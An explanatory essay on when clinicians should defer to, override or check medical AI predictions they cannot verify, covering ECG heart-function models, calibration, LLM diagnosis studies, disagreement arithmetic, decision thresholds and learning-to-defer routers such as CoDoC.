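# When clinicians should defer to AI predictions they cannot verify

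## What it means for a clinician to be unable to verify a prediction

Medical prediction models use data about a patient, such as images, heart tracings, blood results or notes in the record, to estimate what disease the patient has or will get. Often a clinician can check the answer against the same data. If a model marks a fracture on an X-ray, a radiologist can look at the spot and see whether the bone is broken. But some models now make unverifiable predictions, which the clinician cannot confirm from the data available at the moment of decision, though a later test or the patient's later course may confirm them. When such a prediction conflicts with the clinician's own judgement, the clinician can defer to it (act on it anyway), override it, or order a further check and wait.

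Software that detects a weak heart from an electrocardiogram (ECG) is a simple example of a prediction that a clinician cannot verify from the same data. An ECG records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. It is cheap and nearly every clinic has one, but a doctor cannot read from it how well the heart pumps. Cardiologists measure that with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that shows the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that each beat pushes out. In 2019 Attia and colleagues trained a neural network on ECGs paired with ultrasound results from over 44,000 patients, and it could pick out low ejection fractions from the ECG alone. The review *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* reports that the tracing holds information about the heart's structure that a human reader cannot extract. So a cardiologist can find nothing wrong with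 a tracing and still get a warning of a weak heart from the software. The cardiologist can check that warning with an ultrasound scan, but not by studying the tracing for longer.

### Four reasons a clinician cannot check

In the heart case the sign is invisible, so the clinician cannot verify the prediction until somebody does a scan. The clinician has to decide whether the scan is worth its cost and delay.

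Predictions about the future are harder to verify. Suppose a model looks at a normal mammogram and gives a woman a 5% risk of breast cancer within five years. No test can confirm that today, because the cancer may not exist yet. Her outcome won't confirm or refute it either. If she develops cancer, the model may still have been right, since one in twenty women with that risk would be expected to. If her doctors act on the warning and prevent the disease, the prediction will look like a false alarm. It can also be unclear whether a model has detected a hidden sign or predicted a future event. In the early ECG work, patients whom the model flagged despite a normal ultrasound were more likely to develop weak heart function later, so some of the "errors" may have been early detections.

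The reference standard is the best available way of establishing the truth, such as a biopsy, an expert panel or the patient's later outcome. With open-ended advice, there may be no agreed right answer. For example, good physicians may disagree about a large language model's advice on managing an elderly patient with several illnesses (a large language model is a text-generating system such as the one behind ChatGPT). Test designers usually rely on physicians' judgement instead. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a July 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, includes a table of nine current benchmarks. One of them, HealthBench, grades models on 5,000 health conversations against 48,562 criteria that physicians wrote. Another, SCT-Bench, tests how a model thinks new information should change a diagnosis or plan, and scores the reply by how a panel of experts answered. This works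 well enough while the models are worse than the panel. A model that is better than the panel loses marks wherever it disagrees with the panel, and the score does not show which disagreements were improvements.

Sometimes a test can verify a prediction, but clinicians have to act before they get the result. Blood cultures, for example, can take days to confirm an infection that needs antibiotics within hours. The delay can also depend on the setting. In a clinic with a three-month wait for ultrasound, clinicians cannot check the ECG warning until the scan is done.

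### Judging a model by its record

A clinician who cannot verify an individual prediction can still check how often the model has been right before. *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm* (Carter, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial descendant of the 2019 model on patients from four American health systems. None of the four was a main training site, so the study is an external validation, a test on patients from hospitals or periods that did not supply the training data. Each patient had an ECG and an ultrasound within 30 days of each other. The ultrasound was the reference standard, and an ejection fraction of 40% or less counted as low. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

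| | Ultrasound: low | Ultrasound: not low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model positive | 926 | 2,110 | 3,036 |
| Model negative | 170 | 10,754 | 10,924 |
| Total | 1,096 | 12,864 | 13,960 |

The model flagged 926 of the 1,096 people with the disease, so its sensitivity was 84.5%. It cleared 10,754 of the 12,864 people without the disease, so its specificity was 83.6%.

To interpret a patient's result, a clinician needs to know how likely disease is given that result. Neither number shows this, but the rows of the table do. Of the 3,036 patients the model flagged, 30.5% had a weak heart, so a cardiologist who looks at a flagged tracing, sees nothing and says the heart is fine would be right about seven times in ten. That is still a poor reason to ignore the flag, because it raises the chance of disease from 7.9% to 30.5%, which is high enough to warrant a scan. Deference here means ordering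 an ultrasound, a smaller commitment than the treatment decisions that some other models inform.

The negative row worries me-too sceptics less than it should.

The model cleared 10,924 patients, of whom 170, or about one in 64, had weak hearts. Carter and colleagues suggest that doctors could put off the ultrasound after a negative result when nothing else points to heart trouble. If doctors do this, they will still discover false alarms at the next scan, but they won't discover the missed cases until symptoms appear, because nobody will have scanned the cleared patients.

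Sensitivity was below average in patients under 40, and specificity was below average in the oldest patients. The software rejected 2,040 of the original 16,000 recordings, mostly because of a filter setting on the ECG machine. Counting each rejection as an error lowers sensitivity to 76.5% and specificity to 72.7%. The device's maker, Anumana, paid for the study and employs some of its authors, though it took no part in the data analysis. Other groups have found similar numbers. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases*, a meta-analysis, pooled five external validations of such models, including this one, and found a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 79%.

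Sensitivity and specificity both depend on where the developers set the cut-off between positive and negative. A lower cut-off catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance over all possible cut-offs. It equals the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Carter and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.92.

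The AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Halving every score would change every stated risk but leave the AUC the same. Calibration measures whether the stated risks match how often the disease occurs, so about 20% of patients given a 20% risk should have it. A model can rank well and be badly calibrated. In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) ran a public model called EchoNext-Mini on ECGs from 45,878 patients at a Boston hospital. The model ranked patients fairly well for low ejection fraction (here 45% or less), with an AUC of 0.835, but its average stated risk was 39.9%, while only 16.0% of the patients had the condition. On a standard measure of error, the model did worse than if it had given every patient a 16% risk.

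The fault was in the released model, not the Boston data, since the same overestimate appeared on the model's own test set. Otabor and colleagues largely corrected it by multiplying the odds behind each prediction by the odds of the disease in the training data. If 18% of training cases had the disease, for example, a stated risk of 40% becomes about 13%. A clinician who sees one prediction for one patient cannot tell that it needs this correction, but a hospital can by comparing a few thousand predictions with later scans. The device that Carter and colleagues tested avoids the problem crudely, because a US rule restricts its output to a yes or a no and the clinician never sees a probability.

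### Scalable oversight

The general form of this problem is the subject of scalable oversight, the research on how weaker supervisors can reliably judge the work of more capable AI systems. Developers train and check many models by having people grade their answers, which stops working once the graders cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Researchers usually study the problem by creating a gap artificially, for instance by withholding from the supervisor information that the model has. Medicine is a useful test case because the gap already exists there, the supervisors are trained professionals with real responsibility for the result, and a later scan, biopsy or outcome often shows whether deference was right. However, an ECG classifier has no goals and cannot set out to mislead anyone, so studying its use can test whether people can supervise a system that detects more than they do,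 but not whether they can supervise one that deceives them.

### The claim that models exceed experts

The claim is fairly easy to accept for ECGs. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, described a comparison in which the full EchoNext model, which looks for several kinds of structural heart disease, was right on 77.3% of 3,200 ECGs. The 13 cardiologists it was compared with were right on 64%, according to The Loh Down on Science's *AI's on Pulse Patrol*. The developers, quoted in AJMC (2025), said the model alone did significantly better than cardiologists even when they could see its results.

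A broader claim concerns diagnosis and treatment planning in general. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, of a physician, published in *Science* in April, compared OpenAI's o1 models with physicians in six experiments. Five used written cases:

- On 143 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one 78.3% of the time. On a subset of 101 it beat a physician baseline.
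- On 20 teaching cases, two physicians graded how well each answer set out its reasoning. The model got a perfect score on 78 of 80 answers, and attending (fully qualified) physicians on 28 of 80. It was not significantly better at listing the diagnoses a doctor must not miss.
- On five cases about treatment and next steps, the model's median score was 89%, against 34% for physicians with the usual reference works.
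- On six unpublished diagnostic cases the medians were 97% and 74%, but with so few cases the difference fell just short of statistical significance.
- On five cases about estimating probabilities, the model did about as well as the older GPT-4, and 553 practitioners gave much more scattered answers.

Most of the physicians' scores came from earlier studies of the same cases. The sixth experiment matters most here because it used real patients and new human answers. o1 and two attending physicians received the text of the record for 76 randomly selected emergency cases at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston at three points: triage, the first assessment by an emergency doctor, and admission. Each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing which came from a machine, and they could rarely guess.

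At triage, o1 gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. The figures were 72.4%, 61.8% and 52.6% at the emergency doctor's assessment, and 81.6%, 78.9% and 69.7% at admission. The triage percentages correspond to 51 patients for o1 and 42 and 38 for the physicians, while at admission o1 led the better physician by two patients. Both physicians were specialists in internal medicine, not emergency doctors. The scoring was also not very reliable, as the two raters gave the same score only 54% of the time.

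I would still take the result as good evidence that the model was at least as good as these physicians at this task.

It is less informative about deference, because totals like these don't show how often the model was right where a physician was wrong, or the reverse. A clinician who disagrees with the model needs to know that. The model was also wrong in a third of triage cases. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, pointed out that the paper doesn't analyze where or for whom the model fails.

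*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) called its results "superhuman", a word dropped from the later version in *Science*. Brodeur and colleagues now write that language models have "eclipsed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning", and that prospective trials in real care are urgently needed, along with studies of how clinicians and models work together. They also want hospitals to monitor safety, efficiency and cost as well as accuracy. They call the emergency experiment a proof of concept, because emergency decisions are mainly about who needs care first, where patients should go and what to do immediately. The study used only text, without images or physical examinations. Brodeur pointed out in eWeek's *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that a model can name the right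 disease and also recommend unnecessary tests that expose the patient to harm, which diagnostic scores don't measure.

The models in the study are old. OpenAI released o1-preview, which did the written cases, in September 2024, and o1, which did the emergency cases, that December. Much stronger models now exist. In October 2026 Microsoft announced a diagnostic tool that it says is more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). The gap in accuracy is therefore probably wider today than Brodeur and colleagues found. Newer models do not solve the problems with the tests, though. *Benchmark bickering* (Kucharski) describes a dispute over a paper in which general models such as Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 beat specialist medical tools. OpenEvidence, which makes one of those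 tools, objected that the general models may already have been exposed to the test questions.

The *Nature Medicine* comment reviews the *Science* paper and seven other comparisons of physicians and AI. The AI scored higher in all eight. Most used invented or tidied-up cases, or actors playing patients, and the comment concludes that the findings "do not establish safety or effectiveness in real patient care". It also cites NOHARM, a benchmark built from 100 real requests by primary-care doctors for specialist advice. The 31 language models tested made recommendations that could cause severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and a model's score on medical knowledge only moderately predicted its safety.

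Three of the eight comparisons included physicians who had the AI's help, and those physicians never beat the AI working alone. On treatment planning, physicians scored 35.7% unaided and 43.0% with GPT-4, which scored 43.7% by itself. Xing suspects that the doctors were unconsciously deferring to it. On diagnosis, however, physicians scored 74% unaided and 76% with GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians who had its help mostly did not adopt its answers.

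## The arithmetic of deferring, overriding and checking

Whether a clinician should defer to the model depends on how often each of them is right when they disagree.

Suppose a reference standard later settled 1,000 past cases of a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has a particular disease. The model was right in 900 cases and the clinician, working without it, in 800. Both were right in 740, only the model in 160, only the clinician in 60, and neither in 40. Because there were only two possible answers, they disagreed in the 220 cases where only one was right and agreed in the rest, including the 40 that both got wrong.

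If the clinician defers in every disagreement, she is right in 900 cases. If she always overrides, she is right in 800, and if she tosses a coin, in about 850. If she judges case by case, she is right in 740 plus however many of the 220 disagreements she settles correctly. She therefore does better than always deferring only if she settles more than 160 of the 220 correctly, or 72.7%. A clinician who picks the right side 65% of the time ends up with 883 right answers, 17 fewer than if she had always deferred.

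She can get up to 160 cases wrong through under-reliance (rejecting correct advice), but at most 60 through automation bias (accepting wrong advice). If she keeps her own answer in 40% of the cases where only the model is right, she gets 64 wrong, more than the 60 she could get right by keeping her own answer whenever only she is right. The physicians who scored 76% on diagnosis with GPT-4's help, when GPT-4 alone scored 92%, seem to have had this problem.

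An August 2026 essay in JAMA, as reported by Medical Economics, generalizes from results like these. It argues that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, AI alone also beats the combination, and that keeping humans in the loop to correct errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". The arithmetic supports this only for clinicians who fall short of the break-even, which depends on more than whether the AI or the clinician is better overall. The table below shows two variations of the example.

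| | First example | Less shared error | Model does worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 740 | 700 | 600 |
| Only model right | 160 | 200 | 150 |
| Only clinician right | 60 | 100 | 200 |
| Neither right | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| Model's total | 900 | 900 | 750 |
| Clinician's total | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Disagreements | 220 | 300 | 350 |
| Better blanket rule | Defer (900) | Defer (900) | Override (800) |
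| Break-even for case-by-case judgement | 72.7% | 66.7% | 57.1% |
| Right answers with a perfect test on disagreements | 960 | 1,000 | 950 |

In the middle column the totals are the same as before, but the clinician and the model never make the same mistake. Her judgement can therefore add more, and the break-even falls to 66.7%. If she instead missed every case that the model missed, they would disagree only 100 times, the model would be right each time, and no amount of judgement could improve on deference. In general, the break-even is one half, plus the gap between the two totals divided by twice the number of disagreements. The 2026 working paper *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* also separates how much the AI adds to what the human already knows from how badly the human distorts its advice when using it.

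The last column could describe the same model at another hospital, where it gets only 750 cases right. The clinician's accuracy hasn't changed, but always deferring to the model now gives 50 fewer right answers per 1,000 cases than ignoring it. A doctor who moves between the two hospitals would need opposite habits, and she couldn't tell this from a single prediction on a screen.

In the first example, adding a perfect test for the 220 disagreements raises the total from 900 to 960, which is one corrected answer for every 3.7 tests. Testing the other 780 patients as well would catch the 40 shared errors, at 19.5 tests each. Testing only the disagreements therefore takes fewer tests per correction, but it misses the shared errors. A colleague or a second model could break the tie instead of a scan, but following the tie-breaker improves on the total of 900 only if it is right in more than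 72.7% of the disagreements, and a colleague with the same training may well repeat the first clinician's mistakes.

### Unequal harms

A missed disease and a false alarm are rarely equally bad, but counting right answers gives them the same weight. Pauker and Kassirer introduced the standard way of weighing the two errors in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, which applies it in rural Burkina Faso. *The threshold model revisited* describes this method as comparing the expected results of treating and not treating.

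Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, compared with leaving her untreated, and H the harm of treating a patient who doesn't have it. If the probability of disease is p, treatment gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p. It is worth giving when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B).

*Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes the same threshold as 1/(1 + B/H). If missing the disease is four times as bad as treating a healthy person, B/H is 4 and the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that doctors may treat for malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

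The formula needs a calibrated risk. EchoNext-Mini, the ECG model that overestimated risk in Boston, might give a patient a 40% risk that correction reduces to about 13%. With a treatment threshold of 20%, a clinician would treat the patient based on the uncorrected risk but not the corrected one. A disagreement between the clinician and the model doesn't affect this decision if both estimates are on the same side of the threshold. If the clinician estimates the risk at 30% and the model estimates it at 60%, the clinician can treat the patient without working out which estimate is right.

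Unequal harms can also make it right to override a model that is usually right. Suppose that in 140 of the 220 disagreements in the first example, the model predicts no disease and the clinician diagnoses disease. The model is right in 120 of these and the clinician in 20. Only 14.3% of the 140 patients are sick, which is below the 20% threshold, so the clinician should defer and not treat. But if missing the disease is nine times as bad as treating a healthy person, the threshold drops to 10% and she should treat all 140, even though she will be wrong six times out of seven. Treating does 120 units of harm to healthy patients, while deferring would forgo 180 units of benefit to sick ones.

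The same reasoning shows when to order a test. Suppose a perfect test has a total burden T, including the patient's discomfort and the harm of waiting, measured in the same units as H and B. Below the treatment threshold, the clinician would otherwise leave the patient untreated, so the test can help by revealing disease, and its expected value is pB. Above the threshold, she would otherwise treat, so the test can help by sparing a healthy patient, and its expected value is (1 − p)H. She should order the test when its expected value exceeds T.

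With B = 4, H = 1 and T = 0.3, this gives three ranges:

- Below a risk of 7.5%, neither test nor treat.
- Between 7.5% and 70%, test, and treat only if the result is positive.
- Above 70%, treat without testing.

The test is worth most, 0.8 units, when the patient's risk is at the 20% threshold. If its sensitivity and specificity were each 90%, it would be worth 0.64 units there. On the same invented harms, an ultrasound scan would be worth 0.70 units for a patient flagged by Carter and colleagues' ECG software (a 30.5% risk) and 0.06 units for one it had cleared (about 1.6%). If T were 0.3 units, a clinic would therefore scan the flagged patients but not the cleared ones. If treatment can't wait for the result, T can exceed the most the test could be worth, and the clinician has to choose between deferring and overriding.

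### Learning to defer

A single break-even figure for a whole caseload is crude, because the model will be better on some kinds of case and the clinician on others. Learning-to-defer algorithms use past cases to work out whether the model or the clinician should answer each new one. Here, "defer" means that the software hands a case to the clinician, not that the clinician defers to the model.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave a widely used version of learning to defer. Each training example contains the patient's data, the true answer and a clinician's answer. The algorithm learns a classifier, which answers the question, and a router, which decides whether the classifier or the clinician answers. Training aims to minimize wrong final answers, whoever gives them. A hospital can also add a penalty for each handover to reflect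 the clinician's time.

The best possible router hands a case to the clinician when the clinician's probability of being right on a case like this is at least as high as the probability that the classifier's most likely answer is right.

It is computationally hard to minimise the count of errors directly, so Mozannar and Sontag minimise a smoother substitute. They add one extra output, "hand over", to the classifier's list of possible answers, and let the software spread a total probability of 1 across the list. If q stands for these probabilities, the penalty on each training case is

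−log q(true answer) − [1 if the clinician was right, otherwise 0] × log q(hand over).

The first term rewards the software for putting probability on the true answer. The second rewards it for putting probability on handing over, but only in cases that the clinician got right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that software which minimises this penalty perfectly will follow the best rule. Suppose that, for some type of case, the most likely diagnosis has a probability of 70% and clinicians are right 85% of the time. The ideal software gives the diagnosis 0.70/1.85, or 0.38, and handing over 0.85/1.85, or 0.46. Since the figure for handing over is larger, the software passes the case to the clinician.

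Training the classifier and the router together can also produce a different classifier. Mozannar and Sontag describe an expert who is perfect on the larger of two groups of patients, and a classifier too simple to fit both groups. The classifier does badly on both groups if it is trained alone. Training it with the router allows it to fit just the smaller group, since the expert handles the larger one.

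A good router also reduces clinicians' workload. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) added an estimate of diagnostic uncertainty to a deferral algorithm and tested it on detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Their algorithm deferred 36% of patients to clinicians, compared with 69% for the standard version, with the same F1 score (a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct).

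Some systems choose which cases to hand to a person without estimating how accurate that person will be. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built a language model that reads medical reports and hands over those where its probability is closest to 50%, along with its main reason for and against the diagnosis. In their pilot study, it handed the 30 most uncertain spinal MRI reports to 20 biomedical researchers who did not specialise in spinal disorders. This method finds the cases where the model is weak, but the person who receives them may be even less accurate than the model.

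### CoDoC

Mozannar and Sontag's method trains the diagnostic model and the router together. A hospital that buys a commercial model usually can't do this, because regulation and intellectual property keep the model locked. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a router that Google and DeepMind developed for locked models. CoDoC's name refers to complementarity, the degree to which the human and the model err on different cases. *Nature Medicine* published the final paper in 2023.

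For each past case, CoDoC uses the model's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's opinion, and the true diagnosis from a biopsy or other follow-up. It doesn't use the images. It divides the cases into four groups, according to whether the patient had the disease and whether the clinician diagnosed it, and estimates how the model's scores are distributed in each group. From this it calculates whether the model or the clinician is likely to do better at each possible score, with an adjustable weight on missed disease relative to false alarms. CoDoC then leaves the decision to the clinician when the score falls within one or more bands, and uses the model's prediction alone for all other scores. It smooths its estimates because, with few cases of disease, many different bands would fit the past data equally well and some would fail on new patients.

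The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Biopsies confirmed breast cancer in 414 of the women within 39 months. In British screening, two readers look at each mammogram, and a third may arbitrate.

| UK mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
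| CoDoC with two readers, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

All the sensitivities look low, probably in part because some of the cancers did not exist or were not visible when the women had their mammograms. The specificity setting gives the more convincing result. It has higher sensitivity and specificity than ordinary double reading and cuts the number of human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false positives, although the specificities in the table imply about 20%.

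Compared with double reading, the sensitivity setting finds about 14 more cancers and raises about 250 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues count its specificity as no worse, but their test allowed a drop of up to five percentage points. The setting improves on double reading if, given H and B, finding one more cancer outweighs about 18 more false alarms.

CoDoC also did well with a different model at NYU Langone Health in New York. Specificity rose from the radiologists' 84.5% to 90.9%, with the same sensitivity of 96.7% and about half the readings. That sensitivity is based on only about 30 cancers, 29 of which were detected. The first model was less accurate at an American community screening centre whose patients were not in its training data. CoDoC, retuned on local cases, still beat both the model and the radiologists there, and cut readings by 55%. This is encouraging for a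 hospital like the one in the last column of the disagreement table, provided it has local cases with known outcomes. DeepMind's *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* says a few hundred are typically enough.

The tuberculosis results best show when such a system can't help. Nearly 24,000 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh, had a chest X-ray and a genetic test for tuberculosis. Radiologists and five commercial models each judged from the X-ray who needed the test. All five models did better than the radiologists. CoDoC still improved the specificity of three of them, by 2.7, 1.7 and 5.0 percentage points, when it handed roughly a quarter to a third of the X-rays to the radiologists. It did not improve the two best models.

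Dvijotham and colleagues checked whether a cleverer router could have done better. They let CoDoC use up to ten bands and deliberately gave it an unfair advantage by tuning it on the test patients, but the result was still barely better than the models alone. The radiologists may still have been right in some cases where the models were wrong, but the models' scores did not show which cases those were. A router gains only from errors it can predict, so the number of cases in which only the clinician is right is an upper limit on what it could add to the model.

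Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found the same obstacle outside medicine. They compared GPT-5-mini with online volunteers on questions about knowledge, long documents and deception. The humans were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, so perfect routing, which sends each question to whichever would answer it correctly, could have raised accuracy from the AI's 68.9% to about 78%. Routing by confidence reached only 69.3%, because the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right. The volunteers weren't experts, so the 8.9% is weak evidence about doctors, but a medical router would fail in the same way if its model were confidently wrong.

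### What these systems assume about clinicians

CoDoC's results come from simulations on old records. The simulations combine a model's score with the opinion a radiologist gave without seeing that score, on the assumption that the radiologist would give the same opinion in the new workflow. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge that only prospective research can show what CoDoC would do where clinicians see the model's output.

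Even if a radiologist never sees the AI's output, the router changes which cases reach her and how many, and she may read a run of difficult films differently from an ordinary mix. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) criticises standard learning to defer for treating people as "static oracles" when the system that delegates to them affects how well they perform. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists further requirements of its own method, such as labelled cases that include the experts' answers and a patient mix that stays the same after deployment.

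Clinicians' performance also varies within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity fell from 82.74% early in the morning to 71.70% by late morning. A drop that size would change the disagreement table, so the right policy might change between eight o'clock and noon. The paper's method gives the router a running record of whether the expert's recent answers were correct, and this method outperforms ordinary learning to defer in tests with simulated experts. The record includes only cases that the router handed to the expert, and each can be added only after someone has established the correct answer. A breast screening programme that waits months or years for outcomes could not update the record during a shift, though it could learn how performance usually varies over a day.

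Most of this research has used simulated clinicians. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real readings of 324 chest X-rays by up to ten radiologists, with and without AI help. The AI alone was right on 92.0% of findings, the radiologists alone on 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI help on 92.3%. Ordinary learning to defer, in which a router gives each case to either the AI or a radiologist, was right on 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. When the router could also give a radiologist the case together with the AI's answer, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases handed over.

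The router needed very little information to achieve this large gain. It did as well when given only which of 14 findings was in question, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, as when it also had the AI's output. A hospital might therefore get much of the benefit from a list of which findings to leave to whom. But Sun and colleagues had to pool the radiologists into one composite reader, because different radiologists had read different images. No single doctor has the composite's accuracy, so the list might not suit any of them.

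### Four zones and what to measure

In *NEJM AI*, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) propose four zones for dividing work between clinicians and AI: human-dominant, AI-dominant, hybrid review and disagreement resolution. The arithmetic can help determine when a task belongs in each zone.

- Human-dominant: the clinician is more accurate overall, and there are few cases that only the model gets right, or nobody can tell which they are. Overriding is the sensible default.
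- AI-dominant: the model is more accurate, and clinicians settle disagreements less well than the break-even requires. Their review then lowers accuracy. On accuracy alone, the two best tuberculosis models look close to this.
- Hybrid review: clinicians who see the model's answer do settle enough disagreements correctly, so a joint judgement beats either alone.
- Disagreement resolution: the two err on different cases, and a good test or third reader costs less than the mistakes it would prevent. Both answer independently, and only the conflicts go further.

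One tool can fall into several zones, depending on the diagnosis. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) found that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, and the model at diagnosing early scarring of the liver. Dividing the work accordingly cut the need for radiologists' assessments by 73.7% to 92.0%. The zone can also change with the model's score. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (2026) found that, with two commercial imaging tools, radiologists were least accurate on the cases the AI classified as low-risk with the highest confidence, because they raised so many false alarms. A radiologist's suspicion is therefore weak grounds for overriding the AI in those cases.

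To decide whether clinicians should defer, override or check on a given task, a hospital would first need its own disagreement table. The easiest part to measure is the disagreement rate, which requires no reference standard, only a clinician's answer recorded before she sees the model's. A silent trial, which runs the model on live patients but hides its output from the staff treating them, can supply both answers. The hospital then has to find out who was right, both in the disagreements and in a sample of the cases where the model and clinician agree. If it tests only the disagreements, it will miss the errors they share, and both will look better than they are.

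The hospital needs a fairly large number of cases to estimate the break-even precisely. In the first example, 1,000 cases produce 220 disagreements, and the break-even of 72.7% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. With 250 cases, the margin is about twelve points. If the disease is rare, most of the 1,000 patients are healthy, so the hospital would learn a good deal about false alarms but almost nothing about missed cases.

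The hospital would next have to show clinicians the model's output and count how often their final answer is correct when they initially disagree with the model, separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong. The silent trial can't provide these counts. For treatment decisions, the hospital also needs the model's calibration near the treatment threshold, local estimates of H and B, and the accuracy, cost and waiting time of the best available test. Most of these can change with a software update, a new scanner, different staff or a longer queue for ultrasound, so the hospital would have to repeat the measurements.

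## Whether reliability alone can justify deference

A disagreement table can show a clinician how often a model has been right, but philosophers and ethicists dispute whether that is enough to act on when nobody can say how the model reached its answer. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) opens with a case in which a physician judges a patient's CT scan to be normal and an AI system detects an abnormality. If the physician looks again and still sees nothing, she has to decide whether to believe that something is there and what to do about it. Much of the dispute comes from treating these two questions as one.

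### Trusting a good record

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that a good record is enough for belief. Their position, computational reliabilism, borrows from a theory of knowledge on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives true results, whether or not the believer understands the process. Applied to the scan, the argument is:

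1. A physician is justified in believing a result if a reliable process produced it.
2. Tests can show that an algorithm is reliable even if nobody can follow its calculations.
3. This model has passed such tests.
4. So she is justified in believing that the scan is abnormal.

The tests include comparing the model's results with known answers and real data, checking that the results aren't an artefact of how the developers set up the model, and looking at the model's history of success and failure, along with expert judgement. Durán and Jongsma doubt that software for explaining models could replace these checks. A program that draws a heat map over a scan to show which areas mattered is itself an algorithm, so somebody has to show that its explanation is faithful to the model.

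Supporters of deferring on reliability alone often point to drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is sure how lithium stabilises mood. In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) uses the name Validation View for the position that a clinician is justified in using an AI device's output if the device has met the standards of safety and reliability for drugs and devices. A convincing explanation can also be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed otherwise.

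The drug analogy gives little support to a model backed only by an accuracy study. A lithium trial compares patients who took lithium with patients who didn't, so it tests the decision to prescribe. An accuracy study tests only whether the model's statements are true. The AI equivalent of the lithium trial would compare patients whose doctors used the model with patients whose doctors did not.

### Which record counts

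A model's accuracy depends on which cases are counted. In the first example of the disagreement table, the model was right in 90% of all cases but in only 160 of the 220 disagreements (73%). It predicted no disease in 140 of those disagreements and was right in 120. In the other 80, the model reported disease and the clinician didn't, and the model was right in only 40 (50%). The CT case is a disagreement of this second kind, so the physician needs the 50% figure.

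A record of past disagreements of the same kind clearly bears on the next one, so Kempt and Nagel (2021) go too far in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* when they dismiss track records as "a global argument" that does not apply to specific disagreements. The difficulty is deciding how narrowly to define "the same kind". A hospital might have seen only three earlier scans from women under 40 with the same scanner and the same previous surgery, which is too few to tell much about the AI's accuracy. No formula determines how far to narrow the group, but it is reasonable to narrow it by whatever is known to change accuracy, such as age in Carter and colleagues' ECG study. Reliability can also differ between hospitals. Durán and Jongsma accept that Watson for Oncology, a system for advising on cancer treatment, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

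A physician can't compile these records during a clinic. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that assessing reliability requires considering the system's users and the ethical stakes. They also argue that acting responsibly on its results typically requires institutions to divide up the work of checking. In a hospital, some staff would keep the disagreement table and tell the physician which row her case falls in.

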